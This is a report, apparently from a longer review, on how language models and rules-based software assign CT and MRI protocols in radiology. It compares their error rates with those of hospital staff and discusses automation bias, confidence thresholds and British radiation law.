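omission rate = patients who needed contrast but for whom the model left it out / all patients who needed contrast

wrong administration rate = patients who should not have had contrast but for whom the model proposed it / all patients who should not have had it

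In the Singapore study, 369 examinations used contrast and 239 did not. The model made 34 errors, an accuracy of 94.4%, but that figure doesn't distinguish omitted contrast from unneeded contrast. If all 34 errors were omissions, the model would have left out contrast in about 9% of the examinations that needed it. If all 34 were unneeded additions, it would have proposed contrast in about 14% of those that didn't.

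Models can be strongly biased toward or against contrast. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, recommended contrast for more than twice as many of the European CT patients as the iGuide did. Radiologists who followed such a model would rarely miss an abscess for lack of contrast, but they would give many patients an injection they did not need.

Researchers should also separate unnecessary uses of contrast from dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 CT patients have had a severe reaction to contrast or have failing kidneys. A model that overlooked all 20 would lose only two percentage points of accuracy, which researchers could easily attribute to chance. Testing the model on a separate set of such patients would show whether it recognises them.

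Staff are more likely to notice when contrast is wrongly given than when it is wrongly left out. The British draft tells them to ask every patient about earlier reactions before the injection, so the flank-pain patient could mention the rash. There is no similar question before a scan without contrast. A reaction also happens in front of the staff, but a missed abscess may be found days later on a ward, where nobody connects it with the choice of protocol. A department could find some of these omissions by searching its records for patients who had a CT scan without contrast and then one with contrast within a few days.

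## Protocol errors: how often, what kind and how serious

Staff make a protocol error when they scan a patient with a protocol that cannot answer the clinical question, or that exposes the patient to a risk a better protocol would have avoided. Wrongly leaving out contrast is one example. The "equal alternatives" in the Toronto study of abdominal CT are not errors, because two different protocols can both be suitable. A model's bad proposal becomes an error only if nobody corrects it before the scan.

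### Kinds and consequences

Errors differ in what went wrong and in what happened to the patient as a result. The flank-pain patient could meet any of these.

| Kind of error | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The scan stops above the bladder | Recall, if the stone sits low in the ureter |
| Phase | A urogram where one pass would do | No visible harm, but more radiation |
| Contrast, left out | No contrast despite an infected kidney | A scan that cannot show an abscess |
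| Contrast, given | The same agent again after a severe reaction | Possible injury |
| Settings | Low-dose settings for a very large patient | Grainy images and perhaps a repeat |
| Patient | Another patient's stone scan | Radiation without benefit |

The same error can have different consequences. For example, a scan that stops above the bladder does no harm if the stone is still in the kidney.

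Whether a scan is an error can depend on facts missing from the request. The American College of Radiology's *Protocol Design and Optimization* gives a contrast-enhanced scan for a suspected kidney stone as an example of a wrong protocol, but some radiologists would choose that scan for a patient with flank pain and fever.

According to Denck and colleagues, errors can enter through the referrer's order, the radiologist's choice of protocol or the technologist's selection at the scanner. A program that proposes protocols mainly affects the radiologist's step, and many errors happen later. Ireland's regulator of medical radiation, HIQA, could place 101 diagnostic incidents at a particular step, and 65% of these happened at the scanner (*Ionising Radiation Incident report for 2024*, 2025). In many of them the request and the patient were right, but the operator picked the wrong protocol or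 body part. One radiographer, for example, scanned a patient's chest, abdomen and pelvis when the referrer had asked only for the abdomen and pelvis.

The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the radiation rules in England, received 447 notifications about diagnostic imaging in the year to March 2024, according to its *IR(ME)R annual report 2023/24*. In 90 of them the operator had positioned the patient wrongly or selected the wrong protocol, up from 79 the year before and 44 the year before that. Another 115 involved the wrong patient. A model that proposed the correct protocol would not have prevented most of these errors unless it had also loaded the protocol on the scanner and confirmed the patient's identity.

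*Radiologists' Input on ED Imaging Orders Can Add Value to Patient Care* (Radiological Society of North America, 2018) reports that 84% of the emergency doctors' imaging orders that radiologists changed had wrongly included or omitted contrast, more often oral than injected. Radiologists changed the body region in 15% and the type of study in 13%.

Some errors are found only by talking to the patient. In *Enhancing patient value efficiently*, radiologists interviewed patients before their MRI and changed 27 of 2,700 already assigned protocols as a result. Ten of the changes concerned the body region, including scans planned for the wrong side, and five concerned contrast. The technologists would probably have noticed a wrong region, but most of the other changes needed medical knowledge.

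Few reported imaging incidents cause serious harm. *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* covers 7,287 incidents, including equipment faults, data problems and wrong examinations. Staff recorded no harm in 27.9%, minor harm in 37.2%, moderate harm in 7.7% and serious harm in 0.8%, or 61 patients. They did not know or did not record the outcome of the remaining quarter, so the true share of serious harm could be higher.

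A recall is a more common consequence, and it can change the diagnosis. Murphy's *Radiologist- and technologist-related errors to blame for most musculoskeletal MRI recalls* describes a review of nearly 63,000 MRI examinations of joints, bones and muscles. Technologists' errors caused 35% of the recalls. Where a radiologist had chosen the wrong protocol or coverage, the new report differed substantially from the first in 42% of cases. The brain MRI study by Kim and colleagues cites a review in which protocol errors were the most common reason for recalls, at 28%, followed by inadequate coverage at 21%.

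### How often people make these errors

The lowest published rates come from counts of obvious mistakes. Radiologists at Santa Clara Valley Medical Center in California counted 18 CT misadministrations in 60,999 studies, or about 1 in 3,400, according to Medical Xpress' *New quality improvement system significantly reduces CT misadministration* (2015). These included scanning the wrong patient or body part, or repeating a scan, without a doctor's order. The hospital then introduced checklists, a clearer workflow and individual accountability, and counted no misadministrations in the next 36,608 studies.

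At the old rate, the hospital would have expected about 11 in that second period, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. Staff may have made fewer mistakes, but individual accountability could also have made them less willing to report them. Neither count would include a urogram that a doctor ordered but the patient did not need.

Broader reporting systems find more errors. In *Online Error Reporting for Managing Quality Control Within Radiology* (2016), staff reported 930 errors in 372,258 examinations over six months, and 390 of them were classed as "exam protocol" errors. That category included missing paperwork, especially in ultrasound, but for CT the most common error in it was the wrong imaging protocol. The paper suggests that undetected or unreported errors are a likelier explanation for the low rate than very high quality. Errors with contrast and other drugs are also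 fairly frequent, at 0.4% of contrast-enhanced CT and MRI studies in a Boston hospital's review described in Diagnostic Imaging.

Software can find repeated scans without waiting for a report. Rose, Viggiano and colleagues (2020), in *A Multiinstitutional Study on Wasted CT Scans for Over 60,000 Patients*, searched the technical data stored with the images from 61,102 examinations at a rural and an academic site and found 4,676 instances of repeat scanning that added radiation. Technologists had scanned the same stretch of the body twice in 1.4% of examinations at the rural site and 1.1% at the academic one. Repeats linked to bolus tracking, in which the scan starts once the scanner detects the contrast, differed more between the sites, at 11.6% and 4.3%.

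A later study from the same university found a repeated pass in 1.4% of 103,752 examinations at five institutions, according to Radiology Business' *Targeting a new quality challenge in radiology*. For CT of the lung arteries in large patients, the rate ranged from 3% to 11.2%. AuntMinnie's *New method bolsters analysis of repeat CT exams* reports that in the 10 protocols repeated most often, the extra passes raised the average dose by about 108% at a rural hospital and 65% at an academic one.

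Problems with timing, positioning or movement cause most of these repeats, and a better choice of protocol would only partly prevent them. A very low repeat rate is not always good, because staff may be accepting images that are too poor to read.

The rates below differ by a factor of about 80, largely because they count different things.

| What staff or researchers counted | Events | Examinations | Rate per 10,000 |
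|---|---|---|---|
| CT misadministrations in Santa Clara, before the new checks | 18 | 60,999 | 3 |
| Reported "exam protocol" errors, all types of imaging | 390 | 372,258 | 10 |
| MRI protocols changed after an interview | 27 | 2,700 | 100 |
| CT examinations with a repeated pass | 1,447 | 103,752 | 139 |
| Staff choices that the Toronto abdominal CT panel graded inappropriate | 13 | 548 | 237 |

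The panel in Toronto judged 7 of GPT-4o's 548 proposals inappropriate, and the fair comparison is with the 13 inappropriate choices it found among the staff's own. A hospital should not compare GPT-4o's result with Santa Clara's 18 misadministrations in 60,999, because the panel reviewed every case, while staff in Santa Clara counted the mistakes that came to their attention.

National figures leave out even more errors. German hospitals must report significant radiation incidents. *Significant incidents during X-ray exposures in humans* (Winter, Schweden and colleagues, 2024) found 252 such incidents from X-ray examinations and procedures in nearly five years, whereas an earlier project had estimated about 1,000 a year in hospitals alone. In England, some busy services had reported nothing for several years, according to CQC's *IR(ME)R annual report 2024/25* (2025).

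The reporting rules also leave out many protocol errors. Most of the German reports concerned a dose above a threshold, which for a CT of the body is a CTDIvol of 80 mGy. An unnecessary urogram at a typical dose is far below that. A stone scan that misses an infection would rarely appear in any of these systems, because the technologist followed the request.

### Errors saved in the scanner

The best-known CT overexposures came from scanner settings. A brain-perfusion scan images the same part of the head repeatedly while contrast flows through it, to show where a stroke has cut off the blood. Over 18 months, 206 patients at one hospital received about eight times the expected dose from these scans, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's first notice, *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2009).

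The hospital was Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Its officials explained, according to Casey (2009), *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai*, that when the hospital introduced a new stroke protocol, staff reset the scanner to override its original instructions and misunderstood one of its default settings. Every patient scanned with that protocol then received the higher dose. AuntMinnie reported that the hospital began to investigate because of hair loss, which is not a common side effect of CT.

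By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, according to its update, *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010). Inspectors found that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications. The agency also warned that a dose too high for the patient but too low to cause hair loss or reddened skin could go unnoticed. An error that doubles or triples the intended dose may therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that multiplies it by eight.

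Smaller mistakes in saved settings are common. Grimes, Leng and colleagues used software to compare the abdominal protocols on two Mayo Clinic scanners with a master list each week for 24 weeks (*Implementation and evaluation of a protocol management system for automated review*, 2016). The software flagged 309 changed protocols, and about a quarter contained changes saved by accident. For example, a technologist might adjust a protocol for one patient and save it as the new default. Most of the mistakes were minor, including 47 that affected only the label on a series of images, but two changed the tube current and so the dose.

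A model that proposes protocols could send more patients to one that already contains such a mistake.

### A rules-based system in daily use

The closest evidence on automatic protocol assignment in live use comes from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, whose system uses fixed rules, not a language model. Chung, Demers and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of an Institution-Wide Rules-Based Automated CT Protocoling System*, studied 317,597 CT examinations from July 2020 to June 2022. For every CT order in the electronic record, the system either assigned a protocol or sent the order to a radiologist.

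The hospital began with basic rules, revised them many times during 2021 and then measured the results for another six months. The share of scans that the system handled rose from 27.4% to 64.5%. The researchers counted recalls and quality reports, which staff file when they notice a problem. The rates below are the number of reports divided by the number of scans.

| Phase | Share automatic | Reports per 10,000, automatic | Reports per 10,000, manual | Recalls, automatic | Recalls, manual |
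|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, July–December 2020 | 27.4% | 1.5 (3 reports) | 1.8 (9 reports) | 0 | 1 |
| Implementation, 2021 | 42.2% | 2.8 (19 reports) | 2.0 (19 reports) | 1 | 7 |
| Afterwards, January–June 2022 | 64.5% | 4.6 (25 reports) | 1.7 (5 reports) | 3 | 0 |

The rate tripled for automatic assignment but hardly changed for manual assignment. In the last phase, chance alone would produce a gap that wide between the two rates only about 4% of the time. There were too few recalls to show whether the two methods differed, with 4 in about 142,000 automatic assignments and 8 in about 175,000 manual ones.

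One possible reason for the rise is that the system took on more outpatient scans, which are probably harder because they need specialised protocols more often. In the pilot it assigned protocols to 53.2% of emergency scans but only 9% of outpatient scans, and by the end of the study the outpatient figure was 65.8%, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The hospital also stopped using the system for children during the study.

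But a change in case mix should have affected both groups. When a hospital starts using rules for its moderately difficult scans, the automatic group becomes harder on average, and so does the manual group, which keeps only the most difficult scans. Since the manual rate did not rise, either radiologists coped well with the harder scans or something else raised the automatic rate. For example, some of the newer rules may have been worse than the first ones, or staff may report a computer's mistake more readily than a colleague's.

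In an audit, researchers reassigned protocols to 450 randomly chosen examinations and compared them with the originals. The new protocol differed from the original in 2 of the 214 examinations first assigned a protocol automatically (0.9%) and 3 of the 236 assigned one manually (1.3%). On that evidence, the two methods were about equally reliable.

The audit also suggests that few errors are reported. If 0.9% of all automatic assignments were discordant, there would have been about 1,300 in two years, compared with 47 reports. That estimate rests on only two cases, but even the low end of the plausible range is several times the number of reports. Some discordant protocols may have been harmless alternatives rather than errors. The audit was far too small to check whether the error rate really tripled, because detecting a change from 1.5 to 4.6 per 10,000 would have taken tens of thousands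 of examinations.

The clearest benefit was speed. For emergency patients and inpatients, 99.9% of automatically handled scans had a protocol within an hour of the order, compared with 75.9% of other scans. Speed matters because technologists at the hospital call for a patient only once the scan has a protocol.

Two features of the system limit how far the study's findings apply to language models. It could send an order to a radiologist, and still did so for about a third of scans at the end, whereas most of the language models described above had to answer every request. Its rules also took account of patient factors such as allergies and kidney function, which Chung's team says a radiologist working through many cases can miss. A model that sees only "left flank pain, rule out stone" cannot take these factors into account.

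### Rare protocols

In the chest CT study from Toronto (September 2026), a language model did well overall but badly on a few protocols. Hosseini and colleagues used 285,123 requests and 18 protocols, and kept a fifth of the requests (57,024) for testing. The model proposed the protocol that staff had assigned in 79% of the test requests. It disagreed with the staff on about 12,000, but some of those disagreements were the staff's mistakes.

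The 300 cases with a consensus of four radiologists help to separate the two. Against that consensus, the classifier scored 80% and the staff 83%. The difference was not significant, but with 300 cases the data are consistent with the classifier being anywhere from nearly 8 percentage points worse to about 2 points better.

Almost the whole difference comes from two rare protocols.

| Protocol | Classifier | Staff's original assignment |
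|---|---|---|
| Lung clot scan plus a later pass for other tissues | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Chest scan after an injury | 7 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| The other 14 protocols together | 230 of 277 (83.0%) | 231 of 277 (83.4%) |

Picking out the two worst protocols after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, and 4 correct answers in 12 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 14% to 61%. A real difference is still plausible, because the two protocols together made up less than 1% of requests and so gave the classifier few examples to learn from.

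The team tried to compensate by repeating the requests for each uncommon protocol in the training data until each protocol had 2,000. Repetition gives those requests more weight in training, but it adds no new wording. If every request for an injured patient in the data contained the word "fall" or "collision", a request containing "kicked by horse" would still be unfamiliar to the model.

The team excluded protocols used less than about once a month, so the classifier could not choose them. It would give a different protocol to every patient who needed one of them. The test excluded these protocols too, so it could not record those errors.

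The two protocols are so rare that getting them wrong every time would lower the classifier's overall accuracy in routine work by less than one percentage point. At this hospital, that could still affect up to about 350 patients a year. The weakness showed up in the 300 test cases only because the team deliberately included at least 10 cases that staff had assigned to each protocol.

Routine orders can hide a similar weakness in programs that choose CT and MRI protocols generally. Radiologists changed only 4% of the orders in Tudor, Klochko and colleagues' *Order Entry Protocols Are an Amenable Target for Workflow Automation* (2018), so a program that never changed anything would agree with them on 96% of orders but miss every patient whose order needed changing because of kidney function or a contrast allergy.

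Hosseini and colleagues suggest adding examples, training separately for difficult protocols or using fixed rules as a safeguard. A prompted model has an advantage with rare protocols because its instructions can describe them in as much detail as common ones, but it may still do worse on them, as Sacoransky's models did.

### What a small test can show

In the abdominal CT study, GPT-4o proposed an inappropriate protocol for 7 of 548 patients, or 1.3% (95% Wilson interval 0.6% to 2.6%). The staff chose an inappropriate protocol for 13, or 2.4% (1.4% to 4.0%). The intervals overlap widely, and a study would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to confirm a difference of that size.

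A test with no errors at all still leaves room for some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

In a Boston trial, technologists took over some protocol assignments from radiologists in training. Radiology Business' *How technologists can save radiologists valuable time* reports that a review of 80 of the technologists' protocols found no errors. The true error rate could still have been nearly 4% by the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about three divided by the number of cases reviewed. The rate was above zero, because other staff reported eight inaccurate protocols during the trial.

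| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 80 | about 1 in 27 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 36,608 (Santa Clara) | about 1 in 12,000 |

In the Dutch part of the Bonn study, ChatGPT-4 chose from the department's list for 300 patients, and radiologists judged none of its choices unacceptable. The true rate could still be one unacceptable scan in every 100, which would mean several a day in a large hospital.

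Serious injuries are even harder to measure. Suppose that 1 in 100 inappropriate protocols causes serious harm, which is close to the share among reported incidents. With 1.3% of proposals inappropriate, about 1 patient in 8,000 would be seriously harmed if nobody changed the protocol. A 548-patient test would have about a 7% chance of including even one such patient. Small tests can identify bad models, since 40 inappropriate proposals in 548 would be enough to reject one, but they cannot show that a model rarely causes serious harm.

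A separate test set of high-risk patients, suggested for contrast, would also work for infected blocked kidneys and rare protocols. The error rate on such a set would not match the rate in daily work, but the hospital could estimate the daily rate by weighting each group's error rate by how often such patients occur.

### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

A tired resident may choose the wrong protocol for one patient and the right one for the next, but a model applies the same instructions to every request, so a gap in them can affect every patient of a certain kind. If the prompt sends all suspected stones to the low-dose scan and requests rarely mention fever, many patients with both flank pain and fever may get the wrong protocol.

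This would make small tests even weaker. Suppose a model always fails on a combination of facts that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 requests. A random test of 548 patients would have about a 58% chance of including no such request and so missing the problem. The Toronto hospital did 29,114 abdominal and pelvic scans in half a year, and if it had used this model, about 29 of them would have been given the wrong protocol.

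There is some direct evidence that models repeat mistakes. Sacoransky's models repeatedly gave wrong advice on bowel contrast, probably because one part of the prompt was outdated. However, language models do not always give the same answer, and answers changed in Çamur's later retest.

People also repeat mistakes, at least when they share equipment or instructions. The overdoses at Cedars-Sinai all came from one protocol. Winter and colleagues describe how staff in Germany scanned the lower spines of 25 patients with a protocol for the discs when they needed to see the bones. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales' *Significant accidental or unintended exposures* (2026) describes one notification that covered 34 patients. When the operator changed the protocol on an X-ray machine, the system switched without warning to a different detector, the plate that records the image. The X-rays came out blank,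 and staff had to repeat them.

About half of the patients in the Welsh report were part of a repeated error. The report covers 119 notifications and 203 patients, and 19 of the notifications, each involving several people, account for 103 of the patients. Some of the repeated errors were equipment faults.

Radiologists can also repeat errors out of habit. Chung's team notes that they may default to a preferred protocol unless they spot one of a few exceptions. The Toronto experts rejected every original assignment for two chest protocols, which also looks more like a shared habit or a change in local practice than a series of isolated mistakes.

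In Hosseini's results, the classifier and the staff tended to get the same cases wrong. The staff's assignment was wrong in 50 of the 300 cases, the classifier's in 59, and both in 29. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 10 cases. Some requests are probably hard for anyone, and the classifier may also have learned the staff's habits from their past assignments.

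The evidence supports the view that errors repeat when many scans depend on one shared rule, setting or default, whether a person or a program wrote it. When a language model handles most of a department's requests, its prompt or training data becomes such a shared source. A mistaken belief about bowel contrast that might once have affected only the patients of the radiologists who held it could then affect patients across the department.

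A repeated error is easier to correct once somebody finds it, because editing a prompt or a rule changes every later proposal. By contrast, hospitals in Ireland responded to 31% of incidents only by reminding staff, which HIQA considers unlikely to prevent the same error from happening again. But editing a prompt or a rule can also introduce a new mistake for a whole group of patients, and the Boston system needs continual edits as the hospital's order names and terminology change.

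## Who checks the proposal and who answers for it

A hospital can have a person check all, some or none of the protocols a model proposes. Checking all of them protects patients only if the reviewer catches the model's mistakes, and it uses up much of the time the model could save.

### The argument for leaving out the reviewer

The argument for letting a model assign protocols without review rests on four claims:

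- The model's protocols match the reference standard as often as radiologists' protocols do.
- The reference standard reflects what is good for patients.
- The model's errors do no more harm than people's errors.
- The model does as well in daily work, and at other hospitals, as it did in the test.

If all four are true, a reviewer costs time without making patients safer.

The evidence that language models choose common protocols as accurately as people do is fairly strong. GPT-4o was more accurate than the staff in Toronto, and several other models came close to radiologists. But a hospital that removes the reviewer needs to compare the model alone with the model and a reviewer together, since two readers who make different mistakes can correct each other. Kanemaru and colleagues in Tokyo provide the best evidence that the reviewer adds very little. Their model alone chose the optimal protocol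 for 738 of 800 requests, compared with 741 for radiologists who saw its suggestions and 750 for residents who saw them.

The claim about the reference standard is weaker. As with the flank-pain request, a panel can miss the same facts as the model, and no study of protocol assignment by a language model has followed patients' outcomes. Defenders can answer that staff often choose from the same few words and so share the flaw, but this holds only if the reviewer would also see just the request. A reviewer who opens the record can find the fever, which neither the model nor the panel could have known about, so review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacked.

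On average, the model's proposals cause harm less often than staff's choices, or about as often. In Tokyo, 40 of the model's 800 proposals noticeably compromised the examination, compared with 36 of the unaided radiologists' choices and 55 of the unaided residents'. The objection is that a model can repeat one error across many patients, but staff can then fix it for all of them at once.

A hospital has to look for a model's repeated errors, and a small audit can take months to find one. Suppose it checks one in 50 automatic assignments afterwards, and the model always fails on a combination of facts that occurs once in 1,000 requests. The audit would find one such case per 50,000 requests on average. At the Toronto hospital's rate of abdominal and pelvic scans, reaching that number would take about ten months, and around 50 patients would have had the wrong protocol by then.

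The claim about daily work has the least support, because nearly all the studies used past or invented requests. Prompts also go out of date, as the advice on bowel contrast did in Sacoransky's study. In Boston, quality reports about the rules-based system became more frequent as it took on more scans. A hospital can address much of this problem by recording the model's proposals without showing them to anyone and comparing them with what staff chose. It would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error to be reasonably sure that the rate of serious errors was below 1 in 1,000.

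The argument is most convincing for common requests where one protocol is nearly always right and software has already checked the record for kidney disease, earlier reactions and signs of infection. For rare protocols, the models' inaccuracy is enough reason to reject it.

### A resident working with GPT-5-Thinking

Bahaaeldin and colleagues tested how an inexperienced doctor performs with help from a strong model. A first-year radiology resident answered the same 100 invented requests (50 for CT and 50 for MRI) as their five models, and later answered them again with the help of GPT-5-Thinking's free-text proposals. The table shows how often each set of answers was right.

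| Element | First-year resident alone | First-year resident with GPT-5-Thinking | GPT-5-Thinking alone | Third-year resident alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT or MRI | 92% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Body region | 53% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Contrast phase | 47% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Urgency | 60% | 74% | 80% | 88% |
| Everything right | 19% | 65% | 76% | 80% |

The resident improved greatly, mostly on body region and contrast. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the resident had more clinical experience by the second round and had seen the same requests before. The comparison included only one resident, so it is unknown how much a typical first-year doctor would improve.

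The resident using the model also did worse than the model alone on every element. The gap in overall score (65% against 76%) could be due to chance. Still, GPT-5-Thinking named the right body region for all 100 requests and the resident using it for only 96. The resident therefore probably rejected at least four correct proposals, and the resident's review seems to have made the model's answers slightly worse.

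The third-year resident's advantage over the model was in judging urgency. Short requests contain few clues about urgency, and the models often mistook harmless details, such as planning before an operation, for warning signs. A department could let a model propose the protocol and have a person decide how urgent the scan is.

Many European hospitals could not copy the set-up because, according to Bahaaeldin and colleagues, it is nearly impossible in practice for them to send identifiable patient data to the companies that run the strongest models. The three open models would avoid this problem, but they got everything right for only 31% to 41% of requests. Newer open models are probably better.

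### When the model is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For the flank-pain patient, a radiologist might accept the stone scan without opening the record, or not think of infection because the program gave no warning.

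The most direct evidence for protocol assignment comes from the Tokyo study, where the model's first suggestion was wrong for 62 of the 800 requests. Radiologists overruled it and chose the right protocol in 36 of those cases and residents in 39, each roughly three times in five. Automation bias does not explain all the remaining errors, since some requests were hard enough that the readers might have erred anyway. The model's second suggestion was right in about 32 of the 62 cases, which also helped the readers overrule the first.

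Based on the totals, radiologists also changed a correct first suggestion to a wrong one about 33 times, and residents did so about 27 times. The paper gives 18 and 16, possibly because it counts only the more serious mistakes. The radiologists corrected 36 of the model's errors but added about 33 of their own, so their final score barely exceeded the model's.

Residents gained more because their unaided choices were worse. With the suggestions, they changed from an incorrect protocol to the optimal one in 34 cases and from the optimal protocol to an incorrect one in 12. Those 12 cases are a rough upper limit on the serious harm from misleading suggestions, because people sometimes change their minds when they judge the same request again weeks later, even without suggestions.

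Automation bias could be stronger in daily work than in the Tokyo study. The Tokyo readers knew that researchers were measuring them, and had seen how often the model was wrong on earlier requests and which protocols it confused. The model was wrong about once in 13 requests, often enough to keep them alert. If a better model were wrong once in 100, a radiologist might confirm protocols for days without seeing an error, and would probably look less carefully. According to the FDA guidance, automation bias also increases when users have to act urgently, as they often do in emergency departments.

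### Confirming, passing on or checking

The simplest arrangement is for the model to suggest a protocol and a person to confirm or change it. This keeps a person responsible for every scan but saves little time. In Tokyo, the suggestions cut the average time per request from 8.9 to 7.9 seconds for radiologists and from 13.7 to 11.8 seconds for residents. Neither group could look anything up in the record. If the time fell by the same 13% or so at the British hospital described earlier, where vetting took 31 seconds a request, the department would save about 1.1 hours per 1,000 requests.

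Carefully checking a model's proposal can take as long as choosing without it. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a different task, proposing diagnosis codes. Radiologists at the University Hospital Bonn saw great potential in it, but reported that verifying the codes took about as much effort as looking them up.

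Under the second arrangement, the model assigns protocols to routine requests on its own and passes the rest to a person. This saves more time because nobody checks the routine requests, but safety depends on how well the model recognises which requests are routine. The "Not Enough Information" answer in *Automated Prediction of Radiological Protocols Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* is one sign that a request is not routine.

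In the third arrangement, a person chooses the protocol and the model flags disagreements. Results from Hosseini and colleagues give an idea of how this would work for chest CT. Staff had chosen the wrong protocol in 50 of the 300 test cases, and the classifier had the right one for 21 of these. The classifier was also wrong in 30 cases where staff were right, so staff would have had to recheck at least 51 requests, or 17%, to find 21 mistakes. In the other 29 cases that staff got wrong, the classifier was wrong too. If both had chosen the same wrong protocol, the classifier would not have flagged the request, and if they had chosen different ones, it would have flagged the request but suggested another wrong protocol.

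Using a model only to check protocols saves no time, but its errors are easier to contain, because a scan changes only if a person agrees with the flag. This could suit rare or dangerous situations, such as contrast ordered for a patient with a recorded severe reaction to it. *Automated Protocol Suggestions for Cranial MRI Examinations Using Locally Fine-tuned BERT Models* gives some idea of the potential gain for brain MRI. It cites a count of 140 protocol problems in 4,244 examinations over six months, and an estimate that automation and workflow changes could prevent 37% of them. The estimate does not separate the effect of automation from that of the workflow changes.

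### Setting a confidence threshold

A department that wants the model to handle only routine requests can use the model's confidence to select them. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 past requests, groups them by the model's confidence, and has a panel count the model's errors and the staff's errors in each group. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model's confidence | Requests | Model's errors | Staff's errors |
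|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| 85% to 94% | 200 | 10 | 8 |
| 70% to 84% | 150 | 25 | 12 |
| Below 70% | 150 | 60 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 58 |

Overall, the model is clearly worse than the staff. But if it assigns protocols only to requests above a threshold and staff handle the rest, the combination can do better than either alone. The estimate of time saved is based on staff spending 31 seconds on each request.

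| Threshold | Requests automated | Model's errors let through | Staff's errors on the rest | All errors | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 0 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 38 | 43 | 4.3 |
| 85% | 700 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 850 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 7.3 |
| Everything automated | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.6 |

The 95% threshold gives the fewest errors. Lowering it to 85% saves another 1.7 hours but adds two errors, which a short-staffed department might accept. Going down to 70% saves only 1.3 hours more and adds 13 errors. At 85%, the model's average error rate on automated requests is about 2%, but the rate is 5% among the 200 requests that the lower threshold added. The hospital should therefore compare the model with its staff on requests near the threshold, not on all automated requests.

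The estimate of hours saved is probably too high, because requests that are easy for the model are likely quick for people too. If each took 20 seconds, the 95% threshold would save 2.8 hours instead of 4.3. The error counts also give every error the same weight, however serious it is.

Real results show a similar trade-off. *RadAnnotate* (2026) used language models to label the findings in radiology reports, and sent the labels to a person when the model's confidence was low. With lenient thresholds, the program handled 90% of reports and its labels scored 0.86 to 0.87 for agreement with the correct ones. Stricter thresholds raised the score to between 0.91 and 0.92, but the program handled only 54% to 63% of reports. Confidence values can be too high, so the team also tried calibrating them to match how often the model is right. At the most lenient setting, this cut automatic acceptance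 by 20% and raised the score from 0.865 to 0.890.

A hospital that tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result is partly selecting for luck. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a stricter method for AI agents that make diagnoses. The hospital sets its limits before the test, including how confident it wants to be in the result, and if the model fails the test, every case goes to a clinician. One stage of the method runs the model five times on each case and passes on any case where the answers differ. In the invented example, five errors in 500 are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2% at 95% one-sided confidence. At that rate, the top group would have 10 errors, still half as many as the staff made.

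A confidence threshold cannot reliably catch an error that comes from missing information. The classifier described earlier gave the stone scan 84% confidence for "left flank pain, rule out stone". An 85% threshold would send that request to a person, but a few more words typical of stone patients would raise the confidence above 85% despite the patient's fever. A hospital therefore also needs fixed rules that send certain patients' requests to a person whatever the model's confidence, such as anyone whose record shows a fever, poor kidney function or an earlier reaction to contrast.

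### Language models in daily use

Rajesh Bhayana has given the clearest public account of a language model choosing protocols in routine care, in Toronto, where radiologists accept or change the model's choices. He told Hall in January 2026 that choosing protocols for hundreds of cases can take a radiologist up to an hour a day. The interview gives no figures for how often radiologists changed a proposal or how many errors they missed. A hospital could collect both from its ordinary records.

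No prospective study appears to have compared patients whose protocols a language model chose with patients whose protocols staff chose. The Toronto chest CT classifier, for example, has so far been run only on past requests.

Language models have progressed further in other radiology tasks than in protocol selection. The Bonn hospital runs an open model on its own server for more than 10,000 employees. Nowak and colleagues first tested the service for a week in July 2025 with 22 radiologists, who could use ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as correcting, translating or simplifying reports. None of the prompts assigned protocols. One gave guideline recommendations, and the radiologists reported no critical errors with it. They reported critical errors most often when the model wrote a report's conclusions from the findings.

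The comparison suggests that a model is safer when it works from a supplied text, which is a reason to give it the department's protocol list. The evidence is weak because the radiologists reported the errors from memory in a survey and may have missed some.

### Radiation law in Britain and the EU

In Britain, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* give named people responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan. They do not cover MRI, which uses no ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* describes four duty holders, and each has a part in protocol assignment:

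- The referrer, a registered health professional, requests the scan and supplies the clinical information.
- The practitioner, also a registered health professional, is responsible for justification, the decision that the expected benefit outweighs the harm from radiation.
- The operator, usually the radiographer, is responsible for each practical step that he or she carries out, such as using the scanner.
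- The employer, usually the hospital, writes the procedures and protocols, trains staff and audits their work.

A language model cannot be the practitioner, because it is not a registered health professional. The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, last reviewed in January 2023, concludes that AI can support human decisions but cannot legally replace them.

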